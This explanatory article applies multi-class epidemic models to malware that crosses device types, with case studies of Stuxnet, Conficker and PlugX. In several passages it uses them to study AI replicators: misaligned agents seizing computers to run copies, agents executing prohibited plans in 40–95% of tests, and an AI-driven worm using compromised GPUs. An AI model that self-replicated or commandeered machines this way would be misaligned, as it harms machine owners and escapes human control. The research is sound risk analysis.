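# Malware that crosses between kinds of device, and what it shows about models of multi-host spread

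## How spread between kinds of device is modelled

Malware is software that damages, spies on or takes over computers without their owners' consent. A worm is malware that copies itself from one machine to another, and each new copy does the same. A botnet is a group of infected machines controlled by a common operator. Both terms can apply to the same attack. Mirai, which infected home cameras and routers in 2016, was a worm that built a botnet.

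Many worms spread among machines of a single kind, such as office computers running Windows, but others cross between kinds. Stuxnet, for instance, travelled on USB drives to reach computers that had no internet connection. Crossing makes an outbreak harder to predict, because one kind of machine may catch the infection easily and lose it within a day while another stays infected for years. Epidemiologists have the same difficulty with diseases such as dengue, which passes between people and mosquitoes, and they handle it by dividing the population into host classes. For malware, a host class is a group of machines with roughly the same chances of catching an infection, passing it on and being cleaned. Between-class transmission is the spread of infection from one class to another. It is an open question whether models built on these classes describe real malware, and the evidence comes from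 recorded outbreaks.

AI replicators are AI systems that copy themselves, or the model and software they run on, to new machines, which can then do the same. People who study them look to malware because there are decades of records of real infections and clean-ups, whereas the evidence on AI replicators comes mostly from controlled tests. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) treats cryptojacking, in which intruders use other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency, as the precedent for misaligned AI agents that seize computers to run more agents. It also uses botnet models to decide what counts as a member of a population of such agents.

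### From rates to a matrix

The model uses transmission rates and removal rates. A transmission rate is the number of machines of a given class that one infected machine infects per day while nearly all the machines around it are still clean. A removal rate is the rate at which infected machines stop being infectious, whether through cleaning, a reboot, a patch, revoked access or eviction by rival malware. If the removal rate is constant, the mean infectious period is one divided by that rate, so a removal rate of 0.1 per day gives a mean of ten days.

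With a single class, the basic reproduction number R0 is the transmission rate times the mean infectious period. If an infected machine infects 0.2 others a day for ten days, R0 is 2. With several classes, this formula no longer works, because a machine may infect machines of another class, which may spread the malware at a different rate.

Diekmann, Heesterbeek and Metz (1990), in *On the definition and the computation of the basic reproduction ratio R0*, solved this with the next-generation matrix, whose entry in row i, column j is the average number of class-i machines that one infected class-j machine infects before it is removed. In the simplest case, each entry is a transmission rate divided by the removal rate of the infecting machine. In 2002, van den Driessche and Watmough, in *Reproduction numbers and sub-threshold endemic equilibria for compartmental models of disease transmission*,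 gave the general method that most modellers now follow, which is to write one matrix of infection rates and another of removals and transfers, then multiply the first by the inverse of the second.

For example, an invented worm lives on office computers and servers. Office computers stay infectious for ten days on average, and each infects 0.08 other office computers and 0.04 servers per day. Servers get less attention and stay infectious for twenty days, and each infects 0.025 office computers and 0.03 other servers per day. Multiplying each daily rate by the infectious period of the device spreading the worm gives the matrix.

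| | From one infected office computer | From one infected server |
|---|---|---|
| Office computers infected | A = 0.8 | B = 0.5 |
| Servers infected | C = 0.4 | D = 0.6 |

A and D are the within-class entries, B and C the between-class ones. (Some authors swap rows and columns. The eigenvalues come out the same, but anyone reading B and C off the wrong way round will get the direction of spread backwards.)

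The transmission rate is the hard part in practice. It is the product of how often an infected machine reaches a susceptible one and how often the attempt succeeds, and experiments tend to measure only the success rate. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents half-finished work that already contained a prohibited plan. The agents carried out the prohibited action in 40–95% of cases, compared with 0–5% on normal tasks. That is a high success rate per exposure, but calculating a matrix entry also requires measuring how often exposures happen and how long an agent stays affected.

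Machines that the attacker infects directly, called seeds, are not counted in the matrix. An attacker who keeps adding seeds can make the number of victims rise even when R0 is well below 1, so estimates from data that mix seeds with machine-to-machine infections will overstate every entry in the matrix.

### R0 as the largest eigenvalue

If the invented worm starts on 100 office computers, they infect 80 office computers and 40 servers. This second generation of 120 infects 84 office computers and 56 servers, 140 in all, and the next generation is about 162. The number of new infections per generation grows by a factor of 1.20, then 1.17, then 1.16, and the factor stays there. The mix of newly infected machines settles at about 58% office computers and 42% servers. Starting from 100 servers leads to the same factor and mix.

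That settled growth factor is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix, which Diekmann and colleagues defined as R0 in 1990. The settled mix is the corresponding eigenvector, the combination of classes that the matrix scales without changing its proportions. This mix defines the "typical" infected machine in the usual verbal definition of R0. In this example, an office computer infects 1.2 machines in total and a server 1.1, and averaging those over the 58:42 mix gives 1.16. Infection can sustain itself only if R0 exceeds 1.

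For two classes there is an explicit formula. Diekmann, Heesterbeek and Roberts (2009), in *The construction of next-generation matrices for compartmental epidemic models*, state it in terms of the trace and determinant of the matrix. Written out with the four entries it is

$$R_0 = \frac{(A+D) + \sqrt{(A-D)^2 + 4BC}}{2}$$

With A = 0.8, D = 0.6, B = 0.5 and C = 0.4, the square root is $\sqrt{0.04 + 0.80} \approx 0.917$ and R0 is about 1.16.

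Neither class could sustain this worm alone, since 0.8 and 0.6 are both below 1. To see how the combination manages it, count clusters of infection inside a class instead of single machines, as the 1990 paper does. One infected office computer starts a chain among office computers that averages 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 machines, including the first. Those five infect two servers between them. Each server starts its own chain of 2.5, which makes five infected servers, and those infect 2.5 office computers. So one cluster of office computers leads, after a trip through the servers, to two and a half new clusters of office computers. When A and D are both below 1, the general condition for R0 to exceed 1 is

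$$BC > (1-A)(1-D)$$

which here reads 0.20 > 0.08.

R0 depends on the two between-class entries only through their product. If C is zero, so that servers infect office computers but never the reverse, the product is zero whatever the value of B, and R0 falls to the larger of the within-class entries, 0.8. The outbreak then dies out, but infection from servers to office computers still makes it larger. One infected server starts a chain averaging 2.5 servers, which infect an average of 1.25 office computers. Further spread among office computers raises their average to 6.25. The total averages nearly nine machines, compared with 2.5 if servers could not infect office computers.

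A one-way bridge adds victims without raising R0, but a two-way loop can push R0 past 1, even if the worm rarely takes the return path. With B at 0.5, R0 in the example passes 1 once C exceeds 0.16, which means an infected office computer passes the worm to a server about one time in six.

Faster cleaning in one class can also break the loop. If administrators halved the time that office computers stay infectious, A and C would both halve, and R0 would drop to 0.83 with no change to the servers. Halving the servers' infectious period instead would give 0.95, only just below the threshold of 1, so it matters a good deal which class is cleaned faster.

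Diekmann and colleagues' guarantee that every introduction can take off above the threshold assumes that infection can get from each class to every other, directly or through intermediates. If the link were one-way, so that servers with D = 1.3 caught nothing from office computers (C = 0), R0 for the whole system would be 1.3, but an outbreak that started on an office computer would die out because it could never reach the servers. The servers would then be a reservoir, a class that keeps the infection alive and reinfects devices in another class after their owners have cleaned them. If the office computers also passed nothing to each other (A = 0), they would be a dead-end class.

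### USB drives as carriers

A USB drive runs no programs of its own and cannot infect another drive, but it can carry malware from one computer to another, much as a mosquito carries dengue between people. Some published models of malware therefore give removable drives their own class. If the malware has no other way to spread between computers, the matrix entries for drive-to-drive and computer-to-computer spread are both zero.

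Suppose that one infected computer contaminates 4 drives before someone cleans it, and that each contaminated drive infects 0.5 computers on average. The formula reduces to the square root of the product:

$$R_0 = \sqrt{4 \times 0.5} = \sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$$

That is growth per step, where a step is either computer to drive or drive to computer. A round trip takes two steps, so the number of infected computers doubles with each round trip. Van den Driessche and Watmough get the same square root in their model of hosts and vectors. They explain that an infection needs two generations to reproduce itself in the class where it started.

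Many people prefer to report the 2 rather than its square root, about 1.4. This practice is legitimate and has a long history in malaria research. *Reproduction numbers of infectious disease models* (Van den Driessche, 2017) calls counts of this kind type reproduction numbers. They track new cases in one chosen class, including those that arrive through other classes. Both conventions give the same threshold for sustained infection, because a number exceeds 1 exactly when its square root does. Their values differ, however, so an R0 of 1.4 in one study of USB malware and an R0 of 2 in another may describe identical outbreaks.

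The ambiguity is not limited to USB drives. *The Failure of R0* argues that the value of R0 generally depends on which events the modeller counts as new infections. For example, adding and subtracting the same term in an equation leaves the outbreak unchanged, but R0 changes if the added part is called "infection" and the subtracted part "removal". The threshold for spread remains at 1. For malware, this means that the prediction of whether it spreads depends less on these choices than the size of R0 does, and that any quoted R0 should come with a statement of what counted as a host.

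### From R0 to speed

R0 measures spread per generation of infection rather than per unit of time. If a worm spread ten times faster and defenders also cleaned infected devices ten times faster, R0 would not change, but the outbreak would run ten times faster. Observers usually have a curve of infections over time and have to infer R0 from it.

The growth rate r is the exponential rate at which infections increase early on, and the doubling time is ln 2 divided by r. For one class the link to R0 takes two lines. Infected machines increase at the transmission rate minus the removal rate, so r is the difference between the two rates, while R0 is their ratio. Hence

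$$R_0 = 1 + r \times \text{mean infectious period}$$

If infections double every seven days, the exponential growth rate r is about 0.099 per day. If machines also stay infectious for ten days on average, the basic reproduction number R0 is about 2.

This rests on several assumptions: one class of identical machines, plenty of clean ones left, constant rates of transmission and removal, and no delay between catching the infection and passing it on. Wallinga and Lipsitch (2006), in *How generation intervals shape the relationship between growth rates and reproductive numbers*, show that other assumptions lead to other formulas, which differ only in the distribution of the generation interval, the time from one infection to the infections it causes. A delay raises the estimate of R0. If each machine in the example waited an average of five days before beginning to infect others, the same doubling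 time would imply an R0 of about 3. A worm that has to wait for somebody to plug in a drive has this kind of delay.

They also show that R0 in a growing outbreak cannot exceed $e^{rT}$, where r is the growth rate and T is the mean generation interval. R0 reaches this ceiling if every generation interval has the same length. The choice of formula matters more as rT increases. For the influenza of 1918, with r at 0.20 per day and a mean interval of 2.85 days, the simple formula gives 1.57 and the ceiling is 1.77, a small difference. For hepatitis C, where the interval is around twenty years, the values are 2.9 and 6.8. Malware that sits for years on neglected machines could be closer to hepatitis C.

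With several classes of device, no general formula links R0 to the growth rate r. Diekmann, Heesterbeek and Roberts prove that R0 exceeds 1 exactly when r is positive, but they warn that a high R0 does not by itself imply fast growth. The invented worm's rates imply growth of about 1.2% a day, a doubling time of two months. From that growth rate, the one-class formula gives an R0 of 1.12 with the office computers' infectious period of ten days, and 1.23 with the servers' twenty. The true R0 lies between the two, but choosing the infectious period that would give it requires already knowing the matrix.

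### Four predictions

The model makes claims that real outbreaks could contradict, and four of them are within reach of the published evidence.

One-way bridges do not sustain spread. If infection crosses from one class into another and never returns, and the receiving class has a within-class entry below 1 (each infected machine infects, on average, fewer than one other of its own kind), then infections there should dwindle once the inflow stops. Infection can persist without contradicting this if the within-class entry is above 1, because the bridge is then needed only to start the outbreak, or if the attacker is still adding seeds. A contradiction would be a class that stays infected for many generations even though its within-class entry is below 1, it receives no seeds, and infection that leaves it cannot return through any other class.

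During early growth, the mix of infected classes settles to fixed proportions that do not depend on where the outbreak began. In the worked example, any departure from the final mix shrinks about fivefold with each generation, so the mix should settle quickly if the two classes are well connected. The proportions depend on whether one counts new infections or all current ones. Office computers make up nearly 60% of new infections in the example, but only about 44% of all machines infected on a given day, because servers stay infected for twice as long. Both figures should hold steady, but comparing one with the other would wrongly suggest that the mix had changed. When one class is a pure carrier, such as drives that pass malware between computers, strict generations alternate between all computers and all drives, and the mix settles only in calendar time, where generations overlap.

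Another assumption is that rates stay constant over that period, and it has two parts that can fail separately. First, the rates should not change with the date. Infections plotted on a logarithmic scale should then follow a straight line until clean machines run short, though a patch, a police operation or a new version of the malware would bend it. Second, a machine's chance of infecting others or of getting cleaned should not depend on how long it has been infected, which van den Driessche and Watmough assume explicitly. Chernikova, Gozzi and colleagues (2022) found some evidence against this second part in *Modeling Self-Propagating Malware with Epidemiological Models*. In traffic from WannaCry, the 2017 ransomware worm, the gaps between one machine's successive attempts varied roughly 50% more than a constant rate would produce. They handled this by letting infected machines go dormant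 and wake again. In their model, dormancy slows the outbreak but does not change R0, because a machine that always wakes has the same total active time before its removal. This failure may therefore distort estimates of speed more than estimates of the threshold.

Infected machines act independently of one another, and early in an outbreak each should infect others at a rate that doesn't depend on how many are already infected. *The basic reproduction number, R0, in structured populations* (Neal and Theparod, 2019) describes the standard justification, which is to approximate early spread by a branching process, where each infected individual infects others independently of the rest. Chance plays a large part in this process, so a major outbreak is possible but not certain when R0 is above 1. In the one-class model with constant rates, an outbreak that starts from a single infected machine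 dies out with probability 1/R0, so at an R0 of 1.16 about 86% of introductions would die out. One failed introduction is therefore weak evidence that a worm cannot spread.

Very uneven spreading is also weaker evidence against the model than it looks, because it can arise by chance without any special spreaders. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reports that in simulated outbreaks among AI agents, 53% of the 318 infected agents infected nobody and the most prolific fifth caused 69% of transmissions. In a completed outbreak, each infected agent must infect about one other on average. At that average, if the agents were identical and had constant rates, half would infect nobody and the top fifth would cause about 65% of transmissions.

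Growth per machine that changes with the number infected would be evidence against independence. Crawley and Tanaka show that when AI agents try to add new members independently, the population grows if each agent's chance of success exceeds the fraction of agents lost per attempt divided by the number that each success adds. If a tenth are lost and a success adds two, each agent needs a success rate above 5%, however many agents there are. When agents pool their work, the success rate can rise with their number. A small group with a 2% success rate then dies out, while a group of the same agents large enough to reach 10% grows. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect. Van den Driessche and Watmough found similar behaviour in some epidemic models, where infection persists with R0 below 1 if it starts from enough cases.

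For malware that would be dangerous, because an R0 measured on a handful of machines would not reflect it. Ordinary worms have few obvious ways to cooperate, though a botnet whose operator pools what the infected machines find might be one. AI-driven worms have at least one more. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built a worm in which machines too weak to run a language model send their reasoning queries to compromised machines with graphics processors, so how well an infected household device spreads the worm depends on which other machines the worm has already compromised.

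## Stuxnet and the USB route into isolated networks

Stuxnet was a worm built to wreck the centrifuges that enrich uranium at Natanz in Iran. It reprogrammed industrial controllers, the small computers that run motors and valves in a plant. It is a good first test of multi-class models because it had to cross several kinds of machine to reach those controllers, and each copy carried a log of the computers it had passed through. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011), published by the antivirus company Symantec, gives the most detailed account.

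### The host classes

Engineers program these controllers from Windows computers that run Step 7, a Siemens program. They commonly keep these computers off all networks and move data to and from them on USB drives. Stuxnet could reach the computers through infected USB drives or through infected Step 7 project files, which store a controller's program and which engineers share with each other.

| Host class | Catches the infection from | Passes it to |
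|---|---|---|
| Office Windows computers | Other computers on the network, USB drives | Other computers, USB drives |
| USB drives | Infected computers | Computers |
| Step 7 project files | Computers running Step 7 | Computers running Step 7 |
| Isolated engineering computers | USB drives, project files | USB drives, project files, controllers |
| Industrial controllers | Engineering computers | Nothing |

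Office and engineering computers both run Windows, and the worm could infect either. They form separate classes because their contacts differ. An isolated computer is exposed to the worm only when somebody brings it a drive or a project file.

The controllers were a dead-end class. From an engineering computer, the worm wrote its own code into the controller and hid that code from anyone who looked for it through Step 7, but Symantec describes no route from the controller back to a computer. The controllers' column in the next-generation matrix is therefore all zeros, and R0 would have been the same without any controllers. The worm altered only one Siemens model, and only where that model was connected to at least 33 motor-speed drives from two particular manufacturers, so infected engineering computers in most other plants would have passed nothing on to their controllers.

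Inside the target, the engineering computer was a reservoir of infection for the controller. The worm repeated its infection routine every fifteen minutes, so wiping a controller would have achieved little while it was still connected to an infected computer.

### Project files only, then everything else

The oldest known version of Stuxnet had far fewer routes than later ones. *Stuxnet 0.5* (McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, 2013) reports that it spread only through Step 7 project files and used no flaws in Windows. Somebody submitted this version to a malware-scanning service in November 2007. On an infected computer, it altered the project archives on the disk and on any drive that a user plugged in, and relied on people to carry or email those projects to each other. A computer without Step 7 could not catch it, so the model can leave out ordinary office computers and include only engineering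 computers and project files, which infect each other. The carrier formula covers this case.

The June 2009 version could also spread through shared network folders, servers running a Siemens database and two Windows flaws, one of which the Conficker worm had already used. It could also start from a USB drive that held no project. The March and April 2010 versions improved on this by running as soon as a user viewed the drive's contents. These changes gave office computers a within-class entry of their own and made nearly any USB drive a possible carrier. McDonald and colleagues call the later versions more aggressive and take the change as a hint that version 0.5 had not fully met its makers' goals. They trace no infection chains for 0.5, so they don't measure how much the extra routes added.

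Stuxnet 0.5 stopped spreading on July 4, 2009. Symantec later reported that, over the previous year, it had still detected a small number of dormant copies in project files around the world. In the model's terms, these files left the infectious population on the day the worm stopped spreading, but they stayed infected for years because old project archives are rarely cleaned. A scan that counts infected files would therefore put the removal rate far too low. The copies' wide distribution also suggests that project files alone were enough to carry the worm across borders.

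### Ten seeds

Whenever Stuxnet infected a new computer, it added that computer's name, network domain and time of infection to the record it carried, so each captured copy lists the chain of infections that led to it. By February 2011 Symantec had 3,280 distinct samples, which together recorded about 12,000 infections. All of them traced back to ten initial infections in five organisations with a presence in Iran. The attackers made the first of these on June 23, 2009 and the last on May 13, 2010. The shortest delay between compiling the worm and making an initial infection was 12 hours, and the average was 19 days.

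Twelve hours is very little time for a USB stick to travel from the worm's authors to an Iranian company. Kaspersky's *Stuxnet* (2014), an analysis of more than 2,000 copies by another antivirus firm, concludes that a drive almost certainly did not start that infection. A drive may well have started three others. On May 11, 2010 the worm infected three computers at one organisation, and Symantec attributes all three to the same stick. In host-class terms the seed would then be one drive with three offspring, the most that the worm's own limits allowed a drive. (The log puts two of those infections 17 seconds apart, which is quick work for someone carrying a stick between machines, but Symantec warns that badly set clocks could have distorted the times.)

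The ten seeds spread very unequally. The March 2010 version had a single seed, at the automation firm Behpajooh, and accounts for 69% of recorded infections. That one computer led to about 8,300 infections, compared with 3,700 from the other nine seeds combined. Kaspersky follows this branch to a network that it says is probably Mobarakeh Steel, Iran's largest steelmaker, on April 24, and to companies in Russia and Belarus by July. Two other seeds at Behpajooh, in June 2009 and May 2010, hardly spread. In Kaspersky's logs, the infections at two other firms, Neda and Control-Gostar Jahed, never left those companies.

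The code cannot explain much of this, because the April 2010 version was almost identical to the March one and had five seeds. Chance may explain a lot, since many introductions die out even when R0 is above 1. The seed computer may also have been a different kind of machine. Its network address changed six days after infection, which Kaspersky reads as an indirect sign that it was a laptop that joined the company network only occasionally. A laptop that moves between networks could belong in a separate class, with much larger between-class entries than a desktop.

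The worldwide totals come from a different measurement. Starting on July 20, 2010, Symantec monitored the traffic that infected computers sent to the worm's control servers. By September 29, it had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60% of them in Iran, with addresses in more than 155 countries. New reports from Iran stopped on August 22, most likely because Iran had blocked the connections. The count covers only computers with internet access, so it leaves out the isolated engineering computers Stuxnet was built to reach.

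### Limits that did not contain it

Stuxnet's makers built in limits on its spread, and each one corresponds to a parameter of the model. The worm deleted itself from a USB drive once the drive had infected three computers, so the matrix entry for computers infected per contaminated drive could not exceed 3. This deletion also counts as removal in the model, but its rate is not constant because it depends on how many computers the drive has infected. A drive in daily use lost the worm quickly, while one left in a drawer could hold it until the worm's expiry date.

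As a second limit, an infected computer stopped copying the worm to USB drives after 21 days. The infectious period for this route therefore had a fixed maximum, whereas the standard model assumes that an infected host is equally likely to be removed on any day.

These limits still left plenty of room for the infection to grow. By the carrier formula, if every drive infected the maximum of three computers, each computer would have to contaminate just over a third of a drive on average in its 21 days to keep the infection going, or about one drive every nine weeks. If each drive infected only one computer, the break-even rate would be one drive every three weeks. Offices where engineers swap files on USB sticks probably exceed that rate. Neither limit applied to the network routes, through which the worm could keep infecting office computers for as long as they stayed vulnerable.

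The expiry date, June 24, 2012, set all remaining transmission rates to zero but had no effect on R0 before then. The March 2010 seed had 27 months to spread, and a growing outbreak can infect many machines in that time. Version 0.5's stop date fell twelve days after the makers compiled its successor, so they may have meant the date more as a handover than as a safety measure.

The worm spread widely, though, mainly because it checked for its target at the controller, the dead-end class. This check protected most of the world's factories from harm but did not slow infection among computers. The worm could infect any 32-bit machine running a common version of Windows from 2000 onwards, whoever owned it.

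The choice of seeds made this worse. All five organisations that Kaspersky identifies appear to have worked in or supplied Iranian industry. This made them plausible ways into a closed plant, but it also meant they dealt with many other firms. Symantec attributes the escape to collaboration with partner organisations, and its logs give a lower bound on how often the worm crossed between them. The recorded infections form a set of trees that starts in five network domains and reaches 1,800, so at least 1,795 of the 11,990 recorded transmissions (15%) must have crossed from one domain to another. The logs show an average of fewer than seven infected machines per domain.

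Almost nobody was removing Stuxnet while it spread. The antivirus firm VirusBlokAda first reported the worm on June 17, 2010, a year after its first release, and Microsoft fixed the flaw that the 2010 versions used to spread by USB drive on August 2.

### The finished-tree trap

With 12,000 infections arranged in trees, it is tempting to count how many others each machine infected, take the average and call it R0. That average is 0.9992, which looks like a worm hovering just below the threshold. But it follows from arithmetic alone. In a tree with N infections and s seeds, every infection except the seeds has exactly one infector, so the total number of offspring is N − s and the mean is

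$$\frac{N-s}{N} = \frac{11{,}990}{12{,}000} \approx 0.9992$$

R calculated over all the cases in any finished tree is below 1, and it is very close to 1 if the tree is large and has few seeds. *An open-access database of infectious disease transmission trees to explore superspreader epidemiology* (Taube, Miller and Drake, 2022), which collected 382 trees from outbreaks of human disease, also states that R calculated this way for an outbreak that has died out is "necessarily <1".

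A hypothetical worm triples each generation until clean machines run short, with successive generations of 1, 3, 9, 27, 81, 60, 20 and 5. The 206 infected machines pass on 205 infections, a mean of 0.995 each. Yet the first 40 machines infect 120 others, and this rate of three each is the one that describes how the worm spreads among clean machines.

The overall mean measures what share of the infections were seeds. *Model-free estimation of COVID-19 transmission dynamics from a complete outbreak* covers 1,499 cases in New Zealand, 575 in recent overseas travellers and 924 domestic. The same formula gives 924/1,499, or 0.62. If another 575 infected travellers had arrived and infected nobody, the mean would have fallen to 0.45 with no change in the virus.

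The average is a fair estimate only when R0 is constant and already known to be below 1. Every chain then dies out by itself and the mean cluster size is 1/(1 − R0), so (N − s)/N estimates R0. *Middle East respiratory syndrome coronavirus*, a study of an infection that people catch from animals and from each other, uses cluster sizes to estimate a reproduction number across all detected cases, and separately estimates how many people the first case in each cluster infected.

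For Stuxnet, the size of the largest cluster is more informative than the average. At an R0 of 0.9, a seed leads to ten infections on average, and a cluster of 8,300 would be almost impossible, so R0 in that branch was close to 1 or above it. The trees' overall average does not distinguish an R0 of 1.1 from an R0 of 5.

The growth rate gives a rough estimate of Stuxnet's R0. According to Kaspersky, the worm spread to thousands of systems in the two or three months after it infected the steelmaker. That is eleven or twelve doublings, or about one a week. The infectious period is a guess, but the one-class formula gives an R0 of about 3 if computers stayed infectious for twenty days and about 7 if they stayed infectious for sixty.

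Early generations would be a better guide. Taube and colleagues split their 39 larger trees into earlier and later halves. R was above 1 in the earlier half of all but three trees, and below 1 in the later half of every tree. They caution that investigators may follow up early cases more thoroughly, which would produce the same drop.

To fill in the matrix, an analyst would also sort those early infections by class. Suppose that 40 office computers in the early generations infect 60 office and 8 engineering computers, while 10 engineering computers infect 5 office and 4 engineering computers. Dividing each count of new infections by the number of infecting computers gives within-class entries of 1.5 (office) and 0.4 (engineering) and between-class entries of 0.2 (office to engineering) and 0.5 (engineering to office). R0 is then about 1.58.

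Using the whole tree for this calculation would again hide how fast the worm spread at first. A matrix built from all the infections, multiplied by the number infected in each class, must give those same numbers minus the seeds. Its largest eigenvalue therefore cannot exceed 1, and it will be just below 1 if seeds are a tiny share of each class. Whole-tree counts by class would still show which classes infect which others and which infect none.

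Symantec published the Stuxnet infection trees as a diagram in which colours mark the organisation where each cluster began. The diagram doesn't show host classes or counts by generation. The underlying logs could support more analysis, because they include each computer's name, Windows version and time of infection. They also have a field for the name of an infected project file, which might distinguish infections by that route from the others. The logs have no entries for controllers. They also have none for USB drives, so when a drive carries the infection from one computer to another, the logs show a single link between the two computers.

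### What antivirus firms caught

The samples were not a random selection. Dark Reading's *Stuxnet Iran Attack Launched From 10 Machines* (2011) reports that numerous antivirus firms passed on the variants they captured. The 3,280 samples amount to about 3% of the 100,000 computers counted through the control servers. The article also says that all 100,000 infections go back to the ten seeds, but the logs show this only for the 12,000 they record, so there may have been other seeds whose descendants nobody sent in.

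The logs also over-represent machines that infected others. An infection appears in the trees only if someone captured its own copy or a copy descended from it. A machine that infected nobody can appear only through its own copy, so at most 3,280 of the 12,000 recorded infections can be on such machines. At least 73% must therefore have infected another machine, compared with the half expected if machines were identical and rates constant. The collection bias probably explains much of this difference.

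Symantec noticed that its trees consist mainly of long chains in which each computer infects just one other. It attributes this partly to the cap on USB drives but thinks the small number of samples mattered more. *Reconstructing Patterns of Information Diffusion from Incomplete Observations* (Kleinberg, Chierichetti and Liben-Nowell, 2011) supports this with a proof, developed in a study of email petitions, where each copy carries the names of everyone who signed before. If the number of offspring per member has an upper limit, then as the share of captured copies shrinks, nearly every member of the visible tree will have exactly one visible offspring. In a petition against the Iraq war, 620 public copies revealed 18,119 signers, and more than 94% of those had a single successor. Stuxnet's chains are therefore poor evidence that the cap worked. Counts of infections per computer in the early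 generations are also unreliable, because missing siblings pull high counts down towards one, while the loss of whole branches hides computers that infected no others.

Kleinberg and colleagues also show how to estimate the size of the full tree. Interior members of the visible tree appear in it because their descendants' copies were found, so the share whose own copies were also found estimates the capture rate. For the petition, this was 63 out of 17,562, or 0.36%, which implies about 173,000 signers. The same calculation for Stuxnet requires the number of samples that came from interior machines, which Symantec does not give. A count of 280 would give an estimate of about 105,000 infections, close to the count from the control servers, while 780 would give about 40,000. Publishing that number would allow an independent check on the worldwide total.

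The method assumes that every copy has the same chance of capture, which was plainly untrue for Stuxnet. Antivirus firms only began looking for it in mid-2010, and almost all the samples are 2010 versions. Symantec says the 2009 version may have spread less, or may have been replaced by newer versions or cleaned up before anyone was looking. The worm could update older copies of itself across a local network, so some early infections may now appear only as later versions.

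Isolated computers are a worse problem, because an infection that stopped at one would leave a record only if someone collected a copy from that machine. *The Stuxnet Worm* (Mueller and Yadegari, 2012) cites a Reuters report that Iran appeared to have cleared the worm from Natanz by February 2012. Neither Symantec nor Kaspersky identifies any computer in the trees as being at Natanz, so no matrix entry can be estimated for the classes that mattered most to the attackers.

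## Conficker, PlugX and reinfection between computers and USB drives

Stuxnet's logs show where the worm went but very little about how it was removed from computers. Two other worms that travelled on USB drives, Conficker and a version of PlugX, left a much better record of removal, because defenders took over internet addresses that infected computers contacted for instructions. A server at such an address is called a sinkhole, and it logs the infected computers that contact it for as long as somebody keeps it running.

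### Six years of Conficker

Conficker appeared in November 2008 and spread through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had just patched. About a third of all machines still lacked the patch in January 2009. An update to the worm on December 29, 2008 let it also spread through USB drives and shared network folders with weak passwords. The patch fixed only the Windows flaw, so a patched computer without security software could still catch Conficker from a USB drive or a colleague's shared folder.

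In early 2009 an industry group registered or blocked most of the domain names that Conficker used to receive orders. The attackers lost control of nearly all the infected machines and eventually abandoned them, but the worm kept spreading by itself. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) uses sinkhole logs from February 2009 to September 2014 to measure how fast 62 countries got rid of it.

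Infections in most countries grew, levelled off around the end of 2010, and then fell by a steady percentage. The median decay rate was 0.009 per week, or 37% a year, so the number of infected machines halved about every eighteen months. The decline was about 23% a year in the slowest countries and more than 50% in the fastest. Nearly a million machines were still infected six years after the patch.

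Countries differed far more in how many machines caught the worm than in how fast infections declined. Peak infections ranged from 0.01% to more than 1% of broadband subscribers. After adjusting for how many people ran vulnerable versions of Windows, Asghari and colleagues explained 78% of the variation in peaks with two factors, general computing development and software piracy. People with unlicensed copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates.

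Conficker infections did not decline at detectably different rates in countries with and without national cleanup campaigns (p = 0.54). Australia, Germany, Ireland, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands had centres that passed infection data to internet providers, which were supposed to contact their customers. With so few countries in one group, the test could easily have missed a modest benefit, but it should have detected a large one. The providers may never have acted on the data, since Conficker no longer had an operator and looked harmless. Two North American providers that did notify customers said that some ignored repeated warnings and others were reinfected soon after removing the worm.

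In many countries Conficker also declined more slowly than the market share of Windows XP and Vista, the main systems it could infect. Owners of infected computers were apparently less likely than average to replace them. This suggests that models should treat neglected computers as a separate host class instead of grouping all Windows computers together.

### A decay rate is not a removal rate

The 37% is the rate at which machines lost the worm minus the rate at which machines caught it, and the sinkhole logs cannot separate the two. If no machines caught Conficker after 2010, a decay rate of 0.009 per week means that machines stayed infected for 111 weeks on average. But if they stayed infected for an average of only 20 weeks, the one-class formula gives a reproduction number of 1 − 0.009 × 20 = 0.82, so each infected machine was still infecting 0.82 others on average. (This is lower than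 R0 because fewer vulnerable machines were left by then.) Both accounts produce the same curve, but they call for different remedies, because in the first owners hardly ever clean their machines, while in the second they clean them fairly often and the worm comes back.

Asghari and colleagues tried standard epidemic models but abandoned them. The simplest one fitted the data reasonably well, but for some countries quite different combinations of parameters fitted equally well. It also assumes that rates stay constant for years and that a cleaned machine can never be reinfected, although reinfection was a major problem for some companies. The team settled for a purely descriptive curve, with logistic growth followed by exponential decay.

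A model with several host classes can allow reinfection. But it would worsen the problem of interchangeable parameters, because a class for USB drives adds rates that nobody has observed, while the sinkhole still supplies only one curve per country. When computers and drives reinfect each other at constant rates, both infected populations eventually shrink at the same rate. Conficker's steady decline is therefore compatible with constant rates, but it doesn't show how many host classes were involved.

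### PlugX and the seven-dollar address

PlugX shows the USB route more clearly. It is a remote-access program that hacking groups linked to China have used since at least 2008. In 2020 one of them, Mustang Panda, released a version that copies itself onto USB drives, probably to steal files from computers with no internet connection. SecurityWeek's *Self-Spreading PlugX USB Drive Malware Plagues Over 90k IP Addresses* describes the cycle. The worm moves everything on the drive into another folder and leaves a shortcut with the drive's name. Opening the shortcut displays the files as usual but also infects the computer, which then checks every thirty seconds for other drives to infect.

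The operators later abandoned one of their control addresses, and in September 2023 the French security firm Sekoia took it over for $7. *Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024) reports that more than 2.5 million addresses in over 170 countries contacted Sekoia's server in six months, but only 90,000 to 100,000 did so on any one day. About fifteen countries, led by Nigeria, India, China, Iran and Indonesia, accounted for more than 80% of the infections, according to SC Media's *Infections with abandoned PlugX USB worm continue to be prevalent*. Aimé and Meslay noticed that many of the affected countries have received Chinese infrastructure investment, though they add that China invests everywhere and that the worm had had four years to spread. They also leave open whether it spread from one starting point or several.

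Both totals count internet addresses, not machines. This version of PlugX gives infected computers no identifying number, so Sekoia could log only their addresses. Several computers in an office may share one address, while a home computer may get a new one every day. The same problem affects counts of Conficker, whose sinkhole logged 120 million addresses in 2013, when the number of infected machines was falling towards a million. Asghari and colleagues dealt with this by counting addresses per hour, which leaves little time for a computer's address to change. The hourly count misses computers that are switched off, but it works for comparing rates of decline.

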